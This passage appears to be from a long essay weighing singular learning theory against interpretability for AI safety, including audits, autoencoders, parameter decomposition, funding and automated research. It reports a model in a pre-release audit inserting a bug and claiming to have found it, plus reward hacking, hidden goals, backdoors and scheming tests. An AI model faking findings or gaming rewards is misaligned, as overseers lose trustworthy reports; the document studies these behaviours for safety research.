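Anthropic also applied the lens to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and claim to have found it. "Panic" appeared in the readings as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before its text contained any word related to deception.

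These cases show that interpretability can improve the evidence behind a release decision, but not that it has changed one. SLT has no comparable record. Its closest attempt, the evaluations project with the UK's AI Security Institute, seems to have lapsed.

### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

These successes used fairly simple tools. Interpretability researchers had put much more effort into sparse autoencoders, hoping to break any activation into a complete list of meaningful features, but the results fell short. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In the much smaller GPT-2, a similar replacement lowered performance by 10% with an autoencoder trained on data for the task, and by 40% with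 one trained on general text.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them. SLT has a similar problem because researchers must choose which changes in the data to measure.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and then gave them lower priority. It had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) were also poor. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, including a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But when researchers already knew what they were looking for, the team found it better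 to build a dataset for it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, autoencoders did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Neel Nanda's team now calls its approach "pragmatic interpretability". It chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented this as a turn away from trying to understand models completely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a boring technique that works and argued for a portfolio of methods. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working this way.

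Both sides of the dispute over SLT can use this change of course, supporters by pointing out that a large effort without good theoretical foundations ran into trouble, and critics by pointing out that partial understanding and simple tools were enough to repair a safety evaluation. Google DeepMind concluded that it had relied too long on technical scores, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, without knowing what score would make the method useful. Similarly, correlations between the LLC and stages of training show that the LLC measures something real, but not how well it must do so to be useful for safety.

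### What SLT might add

The best argument for SLT in this comparison is that interpretability researchers have not settled what they are looking for. Sharkey and colleagues say nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and it is unclear how to divide a network into its natural parts. They think theories of generalization are a promising source of answers. But they list SLT among several theories that either have not produced mathematical objects interpretability researchers can easily use or have not been successfully linked to interpretability methods.

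Susceptibilities are an attempt to supply such an object. They can be defined without saying what a feature is, and Gordon and colleagues' theory relates them to statistical patterns in the data. But so far researchers have mostly measured them for attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues consider a poor way to divide a network because one head can do several unrelated jobs. SLT has therefore not yet solved the problem of finding the right parts either.

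SLT researchers also claim an advantage in studying how a network develops. A circuit diagram of a trained model does not explain why training produced that circuit instead of another that fits the data equally well. Part of Sharkey and colleagues' agenda for interpretability is close to SLT's. They agree that the field should learn to describe how mechanisms change during training, and they cite the work on developmental stages. They also hope researchers will eventually connect small mechanisms to large-scale changes, such as those in the shape of the loss landscape as models grow.

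Interpretability researchers can already study training by repeating a measurement at several checkpoints. In the workspace study, Anthropic compared four versions of a model:

- an ordinary baseline
- a version trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks
- a version that had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned
- the same model after safety training

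The researchers placed the word "I" at the start of each answer to 40 ordinary coding prompts and read the lens at that word. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten.

The lens gave almost no suspicious words for the baseline. They were common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more common still, and safety training only partly reversed the increase. The documents were about cheating, so the early signal may partly reflect their subject matter. Still, the lens picked up a change on prompts that gave no reason to cheat, and the words gave some idea of what had changed, which a change in the LLC would not have done. But the researchers had to choose the suspicious words, while the LLC might respond to a change that nobody had thought to describe.

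Interpretability has also suggested a way to shape models through training data. If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect might also change how it acts when nobody asks. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior then improved in the same situations without interruptions. When they removed the representations that the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. Unlike patterning, the experiment did not calculate which training examples to change, but the removal result supports the explanation that the training worked through those representations.

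Neither approach can yet rule out hidden misalignment. Apart from some extensions, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Anthropic's researchers also warn that a well-practiced bad behavior might bypass the representations the lens reads. SLT researchers would have to show that such a behavior recognizably affects the geometry of the loss.

### Parameter decomposition

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combines ideas from both programs. It starts from the fact that degeneracy makes it harder to identify a network's features from its weights and activations. It takes from SLT the idea that networks which generalize well should have extra degeneracy. But it finds that the theory's predictions apply directly only to the global minimum, and it proposes changes to the theory for real networks. It also develops a way to search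 for separate modules using degeneracy.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) followed with a method, partly inspired by the work on degeneracy, for splitting a network's weights into components so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. To see the connection, suppose a network outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂. On ordinary data, both parameters matter and the LLC is 1. On inputs where x₂ is zero, changing b has no effect, so the LLC is 1/2. A good decomposition should likewise show that the network needs a but not b for those inputs.

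The two methods can disagree because the LLC depends on the effect of small changes in the weights, while decomposition tests the effect of removing a component. Suppose a unit switches on whenever a weight exceeds 0.5, and the weight is 1. Small changes to the weight do nothing, so it adds nothing to the LLC. Setting the weight to zero turns the unit off, so a decomposition has to keep the weight.

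In the original method, every component took up as much memory as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. The paper tested this on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

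They trained a second network to estimate which pieces each token needs. Removing any or all of the other pieces, fully or partially, should make no difference. This condition is stricter than only testing what happens when they are all removed at once. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. To enforce this, training includes both random removals and removals that an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

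The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which the average token needed 205. The table shows how well the reconstructed model predicted text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
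| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The last row is about as good as the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10%. That autoencoder replaced activations at only one layer, but in a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The decomposition failed when an optimizer searched for harmful removals. With 20 steps to search, the predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and with 160 steps they diverged by 25. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such attacks would necessarily be desirable.

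The most useful finding for SLT is that pieces of attention layers typically span several heads. Greenblatt had asked why the parts that change during training should match the parts researchers choose to measure. SLT researchers could respond by estimating learning coefficients and susceptibilities for these pieces instead of whole heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest expressing each training update in terms of the pieces it strengthens, weakens or creates. This would show what a model is learning at each step, one of the developmental program's original aims.

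### Scale and outside checks

Interpretability has been applied to much larger models than SLT has, but only for some goals. Reading or steering some of a model's activations works on Claude Opus 4.6. The parameter decomposition, which tries to account for nearly all of a model's computation, was done on a model with 67 million parameters. SLT researchers have sampled around models as large as the 9-billion-parameter reward model, which is more than 100 times larger, but this sampling gives much less detailed information. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale.

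The largest interpretability results are also hard for outsiders to check. Other researchers can't repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 without its weights. They can use the Jacobian lens on open models, and the website Neuronpedia provides readings for these. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains invited responses from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, but such commentary is a form of review rather than replication. SLT researchers mostly use open models such as Pythia, which makes their work easier to repeat. The UCLA study is one independent test of the sampler.

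### A fair contest

Gordon and colleagues came fairly close to comparing the two approaches by matching their clusters with autoencoder features. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. They also found a chain of clusters that follows the parts of an HTML tag, much like a chain of features found in earlier autoencoder work. But they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate, since several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The agreement also doesn't show which method would be more useful for a given task.

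Lyons Keenan and colleagues' backdoor detector outperformed other methods on a shared benchmark, which is good evidence that covariances over sampled weights can be useful. A harder test could use unfamiliar triggers and include harmless but unusual requests to measure false alarms.

Researchers could also compare the two approaches directly on style bias in reward models. They could apply patterning and SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features, to the same reward model and compare the accuracy gained, the side effects and the compute used. SteerRM needs no retraining, but patterning might produce a change that lasts through further training.

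The most informative contest for alignment would be an audit of a model with a hidden goal. Google DeepMind describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained such a goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. A new version could give one team SLT tools and another interpretability tools, with the same training data, weights and computing budget. A third team would only question the model, to test whether either set of tools was necessary. Some of the models should have no hidden goal, so that a team could not do well by always reporting one.

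SLT's claim to offer a better view of training needs a different test. Researchers could repeat the reward-hacking experiment many times with varied documents, so that some models became broadly misaligned and others did not. At an early checkpoint, one team would use the Jacobian lens to predict which models would become misaligned, and another would use learning coefficients or susceptibilities. If the lens predictions were just as accurate and took less compute, SLT would lose much of its claimed advantage in studying development. If the SLT measurements could also be used to identify which documents to change, and retraining confirmed it, SLT would provide something that lens readings alone cannot.

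## Compared with other theories of deep learning, and as a use of money and time

SLT competes for researchers and money with other mathematical theories and with interpretability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They think SLT researchers have the same goal but a different toolkit, and they hope the approaches will borrow from one another. For now, the theories predict different things about different networks.

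| Theory | What it predicts | Where it applies best |
|---|---|---|
| SLT | Which solutions a posterior favors, and how its averages respond to data | Models with an analytic loss and plenty of data |
| Infinite-width theory | How outputs and features change during training | Very wide networks |
| Parameter-function map | Which functions random weights tend to produce | Any network, before training |
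| Computational mechanics | What a good predictor has to keep track of | Networks that predict sequences almost optimally |
| Heuristic arguments | How often a network will produce a rare output | Finished networks with a precisely specified range of inputs |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | How much reward an agent loses while it learns | Idealized agents |

### Networks of unlimited width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. Training becomes much easier to analyze when the width grows without limit. In one version of this limit, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is almost linear in them:

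f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀), which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for x. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that the kernel accounts for such networks' bias toward smooth functions. But the networks learn no new features, because their weights barely move.

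SLT adds little in the limit where a network becomes linear in its parameters. With squared error, the loss is then a bowl with some flat directions, so every minimum has the same learning coefficient and there are no separate valleys for the posterior to concentrate in. But this also makes the limit a poor model for alignment research, which is concerned with which algorithms form inside a network.

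Another way of scaling networks, maximal update parameterization (μP), lets features change no matter how wide the network is. It sets the learning rate to η₀ · (width)ᶜ. The theory supplies the exponent c, and developers find η₀ by experimenting on a small network. If c is −1 for a group of weights, those weights need a learning rate 32 times smaller in a network 32 times wider. Simon and colleagues show an experiment in which the best setting under μP stayed nearly constant across transformers of different widths. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Murfet told Filan that this was probably the main success of deep learning theory, and SLT has no practical result of similar reach.

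However, μP predicts how to keep training working well as a network grows, not what the network will learn. The theory behind it is also incomplete. Simon and colleagues note that it describes an infinite-width limit far from the widths people use, and that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to networks of infinite depth as well as infinite width.

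Murfet doubted that the tangent-kernel theory describes training far from its starting point, and he thought the attempts to correct it lacked SLT's rigor and depth. But SLT has not explained an effect Filan raised, which is that the size of the initial weights can determine whether a network learns features at all. The nearest thing to initial weights in SLT is the prior, which affects only the bounded part of the free energy. Murfet had not thought about this before, but he guessed that the bounded part might be large enough to explain the effect at the sample sizes people use.

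Other theorists study the optimizer. Simon and colleagues cite work on realistic networks trained with the full dataset at every step. An equation for smooth descent, plus a penalty on curvature, describes the networks' entire training path well, and the strength of the penalty depends partly on the learning rate. The penalty gives another reason for networks to end up in flat regions, and it does not require training to resemble a posterior. If theorists can extend the result to SGD, they may be able to predict training directly, whereas SLT researchers rely on an analogy between training and a posterior.

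### Functions, beliefs and rare failures

Skalse's preferred account, based on the parameter-function map, makes predictions even when data are scarce, but unlike SLT, it cannot distinguish two implementations of the same function. Murfet suggested to Filan the example of backup attention heads, which in some language models compensate when another head fails. A preference for solutions that tolerate errors might explain these heads, although he called this speculation. Such redundancy could affect how well a behavior survives further training, but while the weights stay fixed, the model's behavior depends only on the function it computes.

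Neither side has shown what kind of simplicity real networks prefer. Murfet said that some papers suggested, but did not establish, that they prefer low Kolmogorov complexity. Simon and colleagues still list as an open question whether deep networks minimize any precise measure of complexity.

Computational mechanics starts from the data. Suppose coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%, and after each toss someone swaps the coins with probability 20%. An observer who sees only the results and starts at 50–50 should, after one head, be 90% confident that the coin just tossed was A and, allowing for a swap, 74% confident that the next one will be. Predicting the tosses well requires tracking this probability, so the theory predicts that researchers can find it in the activations of a network trained to predict them. Simon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues as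 an especially clear example of the relationship between the data and what a network learns.

This prediction is more specific than any prediction from SLT about activations. But making it requires knowing the process that produced the data, which nobody knows for internet text. It also doesn't determine which of two equally good predictors training will find. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one that predict the same data equally well would need to track the same facts about it.

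Research on heuristic arguments addresses safety more directly, by trying to estimate from a model's weights how likely it is to fail. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The estimate treats events inside the model as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a failure requires two events that each happen once in 100,000 inputs. If they are independent, the failure happens once in 10 billion inputs, but if they always occur together, it happens once in 100,000. The estimate can therefore be far too low if the search for correlations misses one, and a hidden backdoor would be a correlation of this kind. The method also needs a precise description of the inputs, which is hard to give for a model in public use.

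### The learning-theoretic agenda and Kosoy's reservations

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy starts with a desired guarantee, such as a limit on an agent's regret, and looks for an agent that satisfies it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that existing proofs concern idealized learners such as Solomonoff inductors, which cannot run on any real computer because they consider every computable hypothesis. AISI asks for a prior that favors simple hypotheses but still allows an agent to plan, and researchers to calculate the agent's regret, in a reasonable amount of time. SLT researchers instead start with the networks people already train, but they have no guarantee about how those networks will behave.

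Kosoy thinks the two programs could help each other. In her review of the 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability, she called it one of the most interesting alignment agendas, partly because it combines theory with experiments. But she doubted its focus on phase transitions and thought SLT lacked two important pieces.

The first is the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation for any real learner, so Kosoy suggested replacing it in the theory with SGD or with a sampling algorithm that approaches the posterior over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the algorithm takes, just as the learning coefficient helps determine how much data a learner needs. That would help forecast when training will switch solutions, which the selection rule cannot do.

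The second piece is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Transformers might be close to the best any practical learner can do, or their learning coefficients might match some independently justified measure of simplicity. Skalse raised a similar objection, but Kosoy drew a more hopeful conclusion. She wrote that if researchers found both pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning, and maybe learning in general. She also hoped that a universal theory of generalization could help people infer human values, since people also acquire their behavior through learning.

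### One bet among several

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's Alignment Team founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry behind Watanabe's theorems.

Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from its only initial funder, the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. For comparison, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant. In a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK Department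 for Science, Innovation and Technology describes a fund of over £27 million for some 60 alignment projects, or about £450,000 each.

The $160 million grant covers more than SLT. Resolution lists five areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory, and the study of models' "personas". SLT shares the learning theory area with computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning. If the five areas received equal shares, all of learning theory would get $32 million, but neither the launch statement nor the grant announcement says how Resolution will divide the money.

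The founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. If five approaches each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. If they all depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 20%.

The founders also expect the approaches to need each other. In their metaphor, SLT might provide the knobs and scalable oversight might determine how to set them. Learning theory might also help with debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue and a human judges. A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium doesn't help if training never reaches that equilibrium, so AISI asks whether learning theory can detect when a model has reached a local minimum. This would be a narrower task for SLT than explaining deception, but it would fill a specific gap in the debate method.

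### What a grant might buy

A funder could estimate the value of SLT research by multiplying four numbers: the chance that the science works, the chance that it is then ready in time, the chance that AI companies then adopt it, and the benefit it would add to what other methods already provide. The numbers below are invented for illustration. One unit of benefit is what the same grant would add if it funded interpretability work that succeeded and that companies used.

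| Illustrative input | SLT | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the science works | 30% | 90% |
| Chance it is ready in time | 20% | 90% |
| Chance companies adopt it | 60% | 80% |
| Added benefit | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Expected benefit | 0.36 units | 0.65 units |

SLT's benefit is much larger in these inputs because success for SLT means well-founded predictions about behavior that nobody can test, whereas success for interpretability means only the kind of help it has already given with safety evaluations.

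Interpretability comes out ahead in this comparison. Even if companies were certain to adopt SLT, SLT's total would rise only to 0.60. But if its chance of being ready in time doubled to 40%, its total would be 0.72 and it would come out ahead of interpretability. People who disagree only about when dangerous AI will arrive could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same grant.

The benefit matters just as much. Greenblatt's objection is essentially that SLT would add little to direct tests and simple probes. If SLT's benefit were 1 unit instead of 10, its total would be 0.036. The benefit also depends on the rest of the portfolio. If SLT is useful only when scalable oversight supplies the settings, and scalable oversight has a 50% chance of working, the expected benefit falls from 10 units to 5.

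### Short timelines and automated research

Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and they say theory might have to change practice at the frontier within two to three years. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve their list of open problems over the next decade, and note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. If both are right, much of the theory will arrive too late unless research moves faster than usual. Timaeus also missed its deadline for improving the safety of frontier models, which is another reason to keep the second input low.

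Resolution hopes to raise it by having AI systems do much of the research. Its founders point out that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and that AI systems have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. They also argue theory is easier to automate reliably than purely empirical work, because researchers can check a claim with both a proof and an experiment. SLT has some good checks of this kind, such as the exact coefficients of deep linear networks. But the founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models still lack the judgment of the best researchers.

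Automating research might help SLT's competitors more than SLT. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten problems measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. Improving a model's score on a known failure is close to what empirical safety teams already do, while finding the right version of the free energy formula for SGD is much more open-ended.

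*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make people wrongly confident even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Two of its four authors, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, later helped found Resolution. The paper focuses on tasks without clear criteria for success that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Training AI researchers to win human approval on these tasks would leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign of one might be a misaligned model already in use.

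Combining results is also a problem because AI researchers with the same weights and training data may share blind spots. Suppose that ten papers each test whether a model is scheming, and that beforehand the model seems equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model would pass every test, and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption and would pass any model, it falls only to about 17%.

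SLT studies could easily share such an assumption, since many use the same sampler and many assume that training resembles a posterior. If they do, ten agreeing measurements of learning coefficients would provide much less evidence than ten different kinds of test. Resolution's plan to check proofs against experiments helps only if the experiments could show that the assumption is false.

Bowkis and colleagues also see learning theory as part of a possible solution. Developers could train AI systems for research using tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. To justify that hope, they would need to predict how models generalize, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using learning theory and interpretability to learn how. But this makes the plan partly circular, since people would need the theory to trust the AI systems they are using to develop it.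 One way to begin is to test models on problems whose answers are known, and Bowkis and colleagues propose using research that people completed after the models' training data ends.

In the illustrative calculation, suppose automation raises SLT's chance of being ready in time from 20% to 40%, but undetected errors lower the chance that the science works from 30% to 25%. The total is then 0.60, and interpretability is ahead again. Automation would also change interpretability's numbers, so a real estimate would have to revise both columns.

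Some people argue that theory is unnecessary because AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that people will probably work alongside AI systems during any such transition. They add that people will have to oversee AI systems to some degree, unless we trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would help them do it.

### Neglect and the supply of researchers

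If few people work on a problem, each additional researcher may accomplish more. In 2024, Murfet could name only three people, including himself, who had a strong background in geometry and were working on SLT. He also thought it would be embarrassing to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small group could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. This is a good reason to fund a serious attempt, but it weakens as more researchers join. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff, and the founders want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time employees within two years, though many will work on other approaches.

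Money may also be less scarce than suitable people. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and the founders expect that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned stock market listing could bring far more philanthropic money into the field. They say a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much funders can spend, and that their own hiring may make it worse. They don't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. The main drawback of hiring a theorist may therefore be the loss of the other safety work that person would have done, which the calculation above leaves out.

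Some of that work could be done inside an AI company. Resolution's founders chose to remain independent partly so that they can warn the public if they find only obstacles to alignment. Jack Clark also valued this independence in *Import AI 461*. He is a cofounder of Anthropic, one of the companies Resolution might criticize. He wrote that the field needs better alignment methods before AI systems begin to improve themselves.

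### Could a better theory speed up dangerous AI?

A theory that helps developers control what models learn could also help them build more capable ones. μP, a product of deep learning theory, supports this worry because it is useful mainly for training large models efficiently. Simon and colleagues list safety among the goals of learning mechanics, but also faster training and better performance for the same compute. Developers could use patterning in similar ways if they chose a measure of capability as the target.

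Murfet told Filan that if AI capabilities will stall without new theory, SLT could supply the missing insight and bring dangerous systems closer, but that it adds little danger if scaling up existing methods is enough to keep capabilities improving. He leaned toward the second view because capabilities research had needed almost no theory so far. He suspected that alignment did need it. He said he would reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau that theory seemed likely to break. He also warned that a single theoretical advance can suddenly make many others possible, so his assessment could look foolish within six months.

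The rapid improvement in coding and mathematics since that 2024 interview fits the second view. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing its work for dangerous uses. Reviewers can catch a specific training trick, but they will find it much harder to judge what other people will eventually do with a general theorem.

This risk can be large even if SLT never improves safety. SLT helps with safety only if the science works, is ready in time and is adopted, whereas a company could use a partial result to improve capabilities at any point. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the science works, a 50% chance that companies then use it to speed up capabilities, and 2 units of harm if they do. The expected harm is 0.3 units. Subtracting it would reduce the more optimistic estimate for SLT from 0.72 to 0.42 and put interpretability ahead again, unless interpretability has a similar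 expected harm.
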